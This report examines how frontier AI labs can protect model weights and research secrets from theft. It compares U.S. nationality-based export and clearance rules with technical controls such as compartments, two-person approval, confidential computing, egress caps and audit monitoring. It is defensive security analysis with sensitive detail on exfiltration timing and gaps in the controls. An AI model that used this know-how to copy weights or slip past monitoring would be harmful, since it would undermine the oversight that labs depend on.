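# Nationality screening and technical access controls as protections for frontier AI model weights

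## What is being protected, and two ways of restricting access

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. They mostly sell access to their models rather than the models themselves. A customer sends a question over the internet, the company's servers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer. Developing one of these closed models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival firm or a foreign intelligence service that copied the trained model, or learned how the company made it, could get much of the same capability for far less money.

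U.S. law and company practice offer two ways of preventing the theft of model weights. One restricts access by citizenship, through arms-export rules, export rules for civil technology, and security clearances. The other limits what anyone can reach or copy, regardless of citizenship, through measures such as narrow permissions and a second person's approval. AI security proposals often include both. But the two approaches prevent different kinds of theft and burden different people, so this section first describes what could be stolen and who might steal it.

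### The weights file

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and they hold what the model has learned. In a study of weight security, the American research organization RAND (2024) estimated that frontier models need terabytes of storage and expected this to grow. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a newer model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 5.6 at two bytes. A portable drive can hold the smaller version, but sending it out over a one-gigabit connection would take more than six hours, giving a security team a chance to notice the transfer.

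A thief who copies the weights file gets the whole model and avoids nearly all the expense, which comes before the file exists. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and making such a model also takes data and much research. Running it takes computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). It also takes knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training starts, but a thief might work that out from the weights.

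The company also cannot take the model back or monitor what the thief does with it. Moonshot announced that it would publish K3's weights, which would let other organizations host and modify the model themselves (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A thief could do the same without the owner's consent. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that anyone who has the weights could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version.

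In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These statements are consistent only if leaks and thefts are counted separately. Either way, too few cases are on record to show which defenses work, so most of the evidence has to come from engineering analysis and from espionage in other fields.

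### Research secrets

Research secrets are the training methods, designs and plans that let a rival build a comparable model without copying the weights. They range from training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that fit in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to steal. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the mechanism had been secret, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

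Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights let a thief run one model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has enough chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these could still sell the method to someone better equipped.

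The two assets also differ in how many people need them. Most staff who work with the weights never have to read the raw file, so a company can put it behind an interface that lets them query the model but makes the weights hard to copy. RAND noted that many more researchers and engineers must know the architecture, and that it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer." Research secrets also turn up in chat logs, slides, notebooks and conversations over dinner. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the top threat to research secrets. This ranking is expert judgment, not a count of incidents, but it is consistent with the fact that network filters cannot stop people from leaving with what they remember.

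### Who might steal them

Five kinds of thief cover most of the ground:

- A remote intruder breaks in over the network and needs no help from staff. The range is wide. RAND's scale of attackers runs from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion, and its security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a lab's defenses against that scale.
- A recruited insider has legitimate access and steals for someone else, in return for money or out of sympathy with a cause. Some recruits join the other side before they join the company: an intelligence service can train an agent into a strong job candidate and wait.
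- A coerced insider steals under threat. One standard method is to talk an employee into a small favor, reveal afterwards that the favor was a crime, and demand more. Threats against relatives are another.
- A self-motivated insider has no handler. The motive may be a grievance, a conviction or a plan to get rich.
- An employee leaving for a rival may take files. The same employee may also take nothing but experience, and may not realize that part of it belongs to the old employer.

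People move between these categories. A disgruntled engineer who starts alone may later find a buyer, and a recruiter may threaten a recruit who wants to stop.

### Nationality screening, technical access controls and individual vetting

Nationality screening means granting or refusing access because of a person's citizenship or immigration status. Export law uses the category "foreign person," which excludes citizens, green-card holders, and people with refugee or asylum status. A company can apply such a rule by checking a few documents, and the result is the same for everyone with the same status.

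Technical access controls limit what any person or program can reach, copy or send out, and they do not depend on knowing who is loyal. Role-based access ties permissions to a job, so an engineer who speeds up the servers cannot open the training code. Compartmentalization divides secrets so no person sees all of them. Two-person authorization requires a colleague's approval for a sensitive action, such as moving the weights. An audit trail keeps a protected record of who did what and when, and an egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time.

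Individual vetting is a third measure, often mistaken for nationality screening. It means examining one person's contacts, finances and conduct and then deciding about that person. People confuse the two largely because a security clearance combines them. The government investigates the individual, but normally only citizens may apply. Requiring "cleared staff only" around the weights therefore imposes a citizenship rule, though whoever proposes it may be thinking only of the background check. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) calls for "federal vetting and clearance" of staff who work on high-risk models, as if this were a single requirement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more careful, listing cleared personnel "or an equivalent verification process" at their highest level of protection. Such a process could in principle examine a Canadian or an Indian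 engineer as closely as an American one.

A rule is nationality screening if nothing an investigator could learn about an applicant's debts, contacts and past behavior could change the decision. Under individual vetting, those facts can change it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because vetting usually asks about family and contacts abroad, and those questions weigh more heavily on people born elsewhere. They can still pass vetting, however.

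The table pairs each of the five thieves with each of the two assets. An entry means only that an approach could act on the theft, not that it would succeed.

| Kind of thief | Model weights | Research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Technical controls | Technical controls, but secrets lie on many more devices |
| Recruited insider | Technical controls; vetting; nationality screening if the recruit is a foreign person | Vetting; nationality screening if the recruit is a foreign person; compartments limit what one recruit learns |
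| Coerced insider | Technical controls; vetting, where the pressure point is visible; nationality screening if the victim is a foreign person | Vetting and nationality screening, with the same limits; compartments |
| Self-motivated insider | Technical controls; vetting, where warning signs exist; nationality screening only by chance | Vetting, where warning signs exist; compartments; nationality screening only by chance |
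| Employee leaving for a rival | Technical controls; nationality screening only by chance | Compartments, for what the employee never learned; nationality screening only by chance |

A rule that bars all foreign persons also bars any who would have stolen out of spite, but only by chance, because there is no reason to expect citizenship to predict spite. Citizenship might help predict recruitment and coercion, because a foreign government may find it easier to approach its own citizens or to threaten relatives who live within its reach. This argument needs to be checked against the statistics on prosecuted spies.

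Technical controls appear in every cell of the weights column. They are weaker in the other column, and weakest against departing employees, because a company cannot revoke knowledge of a method that someone has legitimately learned. It can remind them of their confidentiality agreement and perhaps sue.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, falls outside the table because it needs neither the weights nor an insider. The technique is often legitimate, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts how, in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by September three U.S. agencies,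 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, were warning of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. How much a laboratory gains this way is hard to measure from outside. Companies defend against distillation by checking customers and patterns of use, since screening employees and securing the weights file do not prevent it.

### Four yardsticks

An access rule can be judged by the would-be thieves it keeps out, the innocent people it keeps out, the assets it leaves exposed, and the talent and work lost because of it.

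Citizenship rules and vetting are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 people at a hypothetical laboratory have access to something valuable, 300 of them are foreign persons, and four of the 1,000 would steal it. If three of the four are foreign persons, a citizenship rule stops three thieves and excludes 297 innocent people. If only one is, the rule stops one thief and excludes 299. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well citizenship predicts theft, while the number of innocent people excluded barely changes. Vetting can also miss a thief or reject an honest applicant, but its errors depend on the quality of the investigation.

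"Assets left exposed" are those a thief can still reach after getting past the rule. In the hypothetical laboratory, the remaining thief has the same access as before. Limiting outbound data transfers or compartmentalizing access would reduce how much the thief could take, even if nobody identified the thief.

The last measure counts people who leave or never apply, and the hours that staff lose to approvals, closed rooms and separate networks. Technical controls cause some of these losses. In the RAND consultation on research secrets, specialists who favored strict security and those who stressed its expense disagreed about whether the protection was worth it, but neither group generally denied that it was both needed and expensive. Whether it is worth the expense depends partly on what a thief stands to gain.

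### What a theft is worth now

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models give a rough measure of what a stolen copy is worth, since a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured that advantage on December 3, 2026, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

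Three months may be too short an estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Part of the free models' performance may also come from extraction that is already under way. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

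A lead of a few months can still make a model's weights worth stealing. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state-backed group as 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. The lead may also be larger than it appears from released models. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists such internal models among the high-value targets for a malicious insider. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that U.S. agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

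Because the gap is short, a stolen copy of a released model loses its advantage over the free alternatives within months, while a good training method can keep improving a rival's models until others discover it or a better method replaces it. Research secrets may now be the better target for a thief with the chips and engineers to use them. They are also the asset that technical controls protect least well.

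## What nationality rules say

Technical controls protect research secrets poorly, so screening people is an obvious supplement. Three sets of U.S. rules depend on citizenship: the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for weapons, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for technology with both civil and military uses, and the eligibility rules for security clearances. They define outsiders differently, so a person can count as one under some of these rules but not others. Employment law limits how far a company may go beyond them.

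### Arms-export rules

The State Department administers ITAR, which applies to the weapons and related items on the U.S. Munitions List and to "technical data" about them. *22 CFR Part 120* defines technical data as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a listed item. This includes blueprints and instructions, as well as software directly related to a listed item, but excludes published information and the general principles that universities teach.

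A company needs the department's approval before it exports technical data. Emailing a drawing to Shanghai is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign person in a California office, which lawyers call a deemed export.

People who are not foreign persons are "U.S. persons." The State Department's *§ 120.60 United States* (2024) and the sections that follow it define them as green-card holders and people whom immigration law calls "protected individuals," such as citizens and refugees. Wording from 1993 had raised doubts about whether some green-card holders qualified, and the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1994) clarified that all of them do, whether or not they have applied for citizenship.

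Under ITAR, an export to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds permanent residency or holds or has ever held citizenship. If China is among them, a license application will almost certainly fail. The regulation's country list, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, names eight countries for which U.S. policy is to deny licenses for all defense articles and services: Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Most ITAR exemptions do not apply to these countries either.

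ITAR allows a form of individual vetting, but U.S. labs cannot use it for their own staff. The eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* applies to foreign companies that already have approval to receive defense articles. These companies may share the articles with employees of other nationalities if they screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with countries on the denial list, such as regular travel there, business relationships, a residence or a salary. Nationality does not by itself prohibit access under this section. A Chinese citizen could therefore pass the screening at an approved company in Germany, but would need a license for the same access at a company in San Francisco, and the State Department has a policy of refusing such licenses.

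Under ITAR, storing unclassified technical data on a server abroad is not an export if the company encrypts it end to end to a federal standard, keeps the keys from third parties and avoids the countries on the denial list. A company could keep encrypted drawings in France without a license, but it would need approval before letting a French engineer decrypt them, because permission to read the data still depends on citizenship.

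### Export rules for civil technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export is the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, is exempt.

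The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* date from before 2013 but match the current regulation on the main points. Under them, a company needs a license if it intends to release controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license. The rule does not cover green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum, and neither does ITAR. It also does not cover anything already published or research that scientists intend to publish freely. A frontier lab's unpublished training methods do not qualify for the research exemption, but they need a license only if they are on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of controlled items.

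Under the EAR, unlike ITAR, a Chinese engineer may be approved. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* in Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials review to assess the risk that the technology will be diverted. They can attach conditions to an approval. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. License exceptions often let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without an application, but no comparable exception exists for nationals of China.

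The rule governs access to technology and does not restrict hiring. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an Indian engineer who previously spent three years at an organization on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations that face special license requirements. A U.S. company may hire this engineer and needs a license only for technology that would require one for India. If the engineer is on sabbatical from the organization, the company needs a license for any technology subject to the EAR, because sharing technology with the engineer counts as sharing it with the organization. The engineer's citizenship is the same in both cases, but the second involves a current affiliation, which an investigator would also want to know about.

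### Dual nationals and former citizens

ITAR and the EAR differ most in how they treat people who have changed countries. According to Boston College's compliance glossary, *Key Definitions*, ITAR counts all past and present citizenships plus current permanent residency, while the EAR counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

Suppose an engineer was born in Beijing, became a Canadian citizen at ten, and now works in California on a visa. Showing her ITAR technical data is an export to both Canada and China, so the policy of denial applies. Showing her EAR technology is an export only to Canada, and many technologies that need a license for China need none for Canada. Giving up Chinese citizenship would not change the ITAR result, because ITAR counts citizenships she once held.

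Either rule can give the wrong result for her. She may have no ties to China except having been born there, in which case ITAR is too strict. Or she may have parents and a business in Beijing, which the EAR's rule would normally miss. BIS examines family, professional, financial and employment ties when a person's status is uncertain, but it has no reason to do so when the sequence of her passports is clear.

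### Security clearances

Normally only U.S. citizens can get security clearances, so a green card is not enough. President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give noncitizens limited access for a specific program or contract if it has a compelling need for their special expertise. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their lives. Their access also can't exceed the level that the government would release to their own country, which for a citizen of China is close to nothing in practice.

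Citizens then go through individual vetting. The criteria are the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. The guidelines on allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference concern ties to other countries. Others cover debts, drug use, criminal conduct, outside activities and past handling of protected information. Officials weigh the whole record, including anything that reduces a concern, and resolve remaining doubts against the applicant. A second citizenship does not disqualify an applicant by itself. Relatives abroad can count against an applicant, and how much depends partly on which country they live in and whether its government is known to target Americans for information.

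An AI company can get security clearances for the staff who handle its weights only if a government agency needs those people to see classified information. A private company's commercial files are ordinarily not classified, so proposals to have cleared staff handle the weights depend on a government contract or a new legal basis.

### One engineer through each regime

The table shows how the three regimes treat an engineer who joins a U.S. lab as a Chinese citizen on a work visa, later gets a green card, and then becomes a U.S. citizen. It also includes the Chinese-born Canadian for comparison. The middle column is for a technology that needs a license for China but not for Canada.

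| Status | ITAR technical data | EAR-controlled technology | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, work visa | License required, with a policy of denial | License required; Commerce assesses the individual | Not eligible, apart from a limited exception of almost no practical use |
| Chinese citizen, green card | No license required | No license required | Same as on the work visa |
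| Naturalized U.S. citizen | No license required | No license required | Eligible; SEAD-4 vetting covers foreign ties |
| Canadian citizen born in China, work visa | License required, with a policy of denial | No license required | Not eligible, apart from limited access up to what the U.S. would release to Canada |

Under both export regimes, the company no longer needs a license to share anything with the engineer once the engineer has a green card. Neither regime requires a further check, though the engineer's relatives, debts, contacts and opinions are the same as the day before. The clearance system excludes the engineer until they become a citizen, which a green-card holder normally waits five years to apply for, and then it examines the person.

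These rules can therefore stop a recruited or coerced insider who is on a visa, but not one who has a green card. They also do not stop a native-born citizen with a grievance. An intelligence service patient enough to place an agent in a company can also wait for that agent to get a green card. Immigration officials screen applicants, but not for whether they can be trusted with a particular company's secrets.

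### Whether the weights are controlled

These rules matter for AI only if export law covers what a lab wants to protect. For most of the industry's history, it did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, introduced the first control on model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration.

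The rule added category 4E091 to the Commerce Control List for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporting such weights anywhere in the world required a license. BIS would presume approval for 18 partner countries and territories, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and presume denial elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the partner countries and territories could instead use a license exception if they adopted specified security measures. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

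BIS excluded published weights from the category, along with closed models no more capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal them. A closed model would have dropped out of the category roughly when an open one caught up. By Raschka's figures for December 2026, open models take about three months to catch up.

The rule did not require U.S. labs to screen employees by nationality. Its license requirement exempted deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese citizen on a work visa at OpenAI could have handled the weights without a license. The preamble refers to persons employed by such companies, whereas the National Law Review describes the exemption as covering "permanent regular employees," which would leave out some contractors and interns. On either reading, the one U.S. rule written specifically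 for model weights relied on where companies stored the weights and how well they secured them, and it left labs to decide which of their own engineers could access them.

4E091 covered only the values that a model learns in training, not research secrets. BIS reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, and that a hostile country without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to produce its own. This reasoning is weaker now that a Beijing company publishes models that trail the American frontier by months, because at least one Chinese developer evidently has enough computing power to profit from a stolen training method.

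BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department said it did this because the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The analysis, from June 2026, treats frontier models as free of export restrictions up to that month. Commerce currently enforces no general license requirement for closed model weights.

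The Commerce Department can still impose a license requirement on a single company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it send an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. The grounds include a link to weapons of mass destruction and, under the EAR, certain military and advanced-computing uses. The department does not publish these letters and does not need to amend the control list first. It has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer reports that BIS is using them more often. A previously uncontrolled item can need a license within a day, and the requirement can extend to the company's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that both happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the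 department required a license to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the country.

It is debatable whether this power covers every foreign person's access to a general-purpose model, because the grounds for a letter concern particular end uses. It is also unclear whether using a model that stays on the company's servers counts as an export. The EAR definition covers the release of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into a hosted model receives neither its weights nor its code.

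The government could also restrict access under ITAR. The State Department may designate an item as a defense article if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage," and a civilian purpose does not by itself keep an item off the Munitions List. General-purpose model weights are not on the list. If the department added them, with the Defense Department's agreement, the policy of denial would bar every visa holder who is or ever was a Chinese citizen, but green-card holders would keep their access.

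### When a model's answer is controlled

A model's answers can fall under export law even when the model itself does not. The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, so a model's text can meet them just as an engineer's can.

Just Security applies this to lab employees. Before releasing a model, a company tests whether it can help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Testers try to get dangerous answers from the model, often using a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. If an answer contains unpublished information required to make an item on the Munitions List, that information is technical data. If the tester is a foreign person, the company may have made a deemed export by letting the tester read the answer.

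A license is a poor fit for this situation because nobody knows in advance what the model will answer. The company may not know which agency to ask, since one answer could fall under the EAR and the next under ITAR. For a Chinese citizen on a visa, a license application for any ITAR-controlled answer would face the policy of denial. Just Security proposes keeping such employees out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers and letting them use the model for other work.

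The size of the problem is hard to judge. Much of a model's information about weapons comes from published sources, and repeating published information is not an export. The difficult case is an answer that combines published facts into a working design that nobody has published. ITAR's definitions predate such models and do not settle this case.

### What discrimination law forbids

Federal law mostly prohibits a lab from going further than export law and reserving sensitive jobs for citizens, even if it worries about espionage. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which Congress passed in 1986, an employer with four or more employees may not discriminate by citizenship status in hiring or firing against a "protected individual." ITAR draws on this statute to define "U.S. person," so the people to whom export law allows access without a license are almost exactly those whom an employer may not reject for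 lacking citizenship. The main exception is green-card holders who do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. They lose the protection of 1324b but remain U.S. persons under ITAR.

The statute has an exception for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A job that needs a clearance can be open to citizens only. A job that involves ITAR technical data can require either U.S.-person status or a license, but it cannot require citizenship, because ITAR does not. For a job that involves only the company's own weights, no general regulation requires such discrimination, so the exception does not apply. An employer may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but that cannot justify a general policy of preferring citizens.

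Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bans national-origin discrimination in hiring, assignments and other working conditions by employers with at least 15 employees. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a citizenship requirement is not in itself national-origin discrimination, but is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Title VII has its own exception for security requirements that the government imposes under a statute or executive order, but the exception does not cover restrictions that a company adopts because of its own concerns about China.

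Employers have often misread the export rules as permission to ask for citizenship. In April 2023, the Justice Department told exporters in published guidance that neither ITAR nor the EAR requires or allows them to limit jobs to citizens, and advised them to keep export checks separate from checks on the right to work. At about the same time, it announced a settlement with General Motors, which had merged the two checks and made green-card holders produce an unexpired foreign passport, which export law did not require. The company paid $365,000 in civil penalties and agreed to separate the procedures. Enforcement has since been uneven. The department sued SpaceX in August 2023 for turning away refugees and people with asylum on export-control grounds, then dropped the case in February 2025, although the statute had not changed.

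Without a legal requirement behind it, then, a lab may not:

- advertise research jobs for U.S. citizens only, or reject a protected green-card holder, refugee or person with asylum for not being a citizen
- keep naturalized citizens away from the weights because they were born in China
- demand a particular document, such as a passport, from noncitizens who have already proved their right to work

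People on temporary visas have less protection. They are not "protected individuals" under 1324b, so a lab can decline to hire visa holders as a group without violating that statute. The policy is still risky because some courts have let such workers sue private employers under 42 U.S.C. 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law. A lab that accepts Canadians on visas but refuses Chinese citizens on the same visas also risks a Title VII claim.

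The citizenship provision in Section 1324b covers hiring and firing but not work assignments. If a lab hires a green-card holder and then keeps them out of the weights cluster, that employee may have to rely on Title VII and would need to show that national origin was the reason. A lab can withhold the weights from every engineer whose work does not require them, wherever they were born, without raising this issue.

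## How technical access controls protect weights, and where they stop

The simplest technical control is to give only the engineers who need the weights access to them. Stricter controls require two people to approve a sensitive action, encrypt the weights while the model runs, or limit the rate of outbound data. RAND's 2024 study ranks such measures by the attackers they could stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lab could build the strictest of them. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier labs.

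### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Training and research leave copies of a model in many places, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. RAND recommends that labs first remove the weights from laptops and other local devices, then confine every copy to a small number of servers that the security team controls and monitors. This blocks theft from a forgotten backup, and the other controls depend on it because a company cannot restrict access to a copy it has lost track of.

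Role-based access determines who can reach the remaining copies of the weights. Most staff can work through an interface that does not give them the weight file, so few need direct access. In the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from October 2024 to end standing access to the weights. Employees would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get approval before receiving temporary access with as few permissions as possible.

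These limits also work against a remote intruder, because someone who takes over an employee's account gets only that employee's permissions. Screening the employee's citizenship makes no difference in this case, because the intruder is someone else.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces narrow this disagreement because researchers who can do their work through an interface do not need direct access.

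Research secrets need compartments because no single server holds them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a progression in which a lab might begin by sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it, then list the authorized people for each compartment and have the login system enforce the list. Against state-backed groups, the lab would give compartments separate encryption keys and have the operating system block access between them, so that even an administrator in one could not read another's files. At the highest level, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a planted agent would learn only part of a training method. Compartments slow research, though, and AI work often requires somebody to combine the parts, which means that person learns more than any one compartment was meant to reveal.

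### Two people for one action

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one person, such as copying the weights to a new server or exporting the key that decrypts them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using cryptography to enforce two-person authorization for these actions, for example by giving each person part of a secret that works only when the parts are combined. They also suggest requiring two authorized people to be present at all times in any room where staff can reach the protected systems.

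The two-person rule blocks a lone insider, whether the motive is money, fear or a grudge. It may even protect an employee under threat, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that the theft is impossible without a colleague. It does not stop two people who conspire. To reduce that risk, the U.S. government's catalog of security controls, on which the SL5 standard builds, advises organizations to consider rotating the duty. The rule also gives little protection if the second person approves requests without reading them.

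### Encryption while the model runs

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a processor has to work with decrypted weights to run a model. On an ordinary server, this exposes the weights to anyone who controls the machine, including a cloud provider's administrators.

Confidential computing keeps decrypted weights inside protected hardware. The processor uses a key built in by the manufacturer to prove what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. The owner's system checks this proof and only then sends the weights or their decryption key. The processor decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server cannot read, and encrypts any sensitive data before it leaves. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

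Confidential computing still had gaps in March 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the isolation, and commercial designs do not promise to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. Chipmakers need years to add these protections, so a lab that wants them by 2028 has to start negotiating early. Confidential computing also relies on careful review of the software the chip accepts, because that software works with the decrypted weights.

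### Egress limits

An egress limit makes weights harder to steal because the files are so large. Two terabytes of weights is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the minimum time needed to send out a full copy.

| Cap on outgoing data | 2-terabyte weights file | 20-kilobyte training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.00016 seconds |
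| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 0.0016 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.16 seconds |

A cap built into hardware works even when nobody notices the theft. RAND introduces hardware-enforced limits at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues treat them as the last defense if all others fail.

The right cap depends on how long the model stays ahead. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model trailed by 93 days in December 2026. Copying two terabytes at 2 megabits per second takes about that long, so the thief would have a model hardly better than the free ones. If the true lead is ten months, the cap has to be about 0.6 megabits per second. These figures assume the thief gets the whole connection, and legitimate traffic would slow the copying further. But some models still work well in a more compact format, so a company should set the cap for the smallest version worth stealing.

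The burden of limiting outbound bandwidth depends on how much data legitimately has to leave. At four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A public service with a million simultaneous users at the same speed would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which could carry the whole weights file in under three hours.

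This difference may partly explain a heated argument among RAND's experts. Some called output limits an incredibly useful tool that need not obstruct legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. A tight cap looks feasible for an internal research cluster but much harder for a popular product. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic first, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area.

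Caps do almost nothing to protect research secrets. A 20-kilobyte training recipe, which is several pages of text, passes through even the tightest cap in the table in a fraction of a second. A cap low enough to stop it would also keep the model from returning useful answers.

### Audit trails and monitoring

A company has to store its audit logs where the people whose actions they record cannot edit them, and RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware at SL4 and above. Software can then search the logs for unusual behavior, such as an engineer opening files unrelated to any current project.

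Monitoring stops a theft only if somebody reacts before the copy is complete. An egress limit gives staff more time to react by slowing the transfer. A 4.4-hour transfer can finish overnight, but a 44-hour one runs into at least one working day unless it runs over a weekend. After a theft, investigators can still use logs to identify the thief. The risk of being identified may deter an employee who plans to stay in the country, but probably not one who has already arranged to leave.

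Anthropic's 2024 plan also included decoys, such as fake model weights. Honest employees have little reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is unlikely to be a false alarm. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development activities and having AI search them for suspicious behavior.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

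The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from a 2024 RAND study, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six national security officials, six specialists from the wider security industry and two insider-threat experts.

RAND researchers compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. They included a route if they found evidence of its use in real attacks, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts also helped rate each route's feasibility, from 1 to 5, for each of five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned defenses to security levels according to which attackers could use the routes those defenses block. Each level includes the defenses of the levels below it.

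| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop | Examples of weight controls added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access restrictions; an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Centralized storage; copy-resistant interfaces; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware-enforced output limits; confidential computing |
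| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

The scale is based on expert judgment about designs, since no one has measured how often labs at each level lose their weights. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

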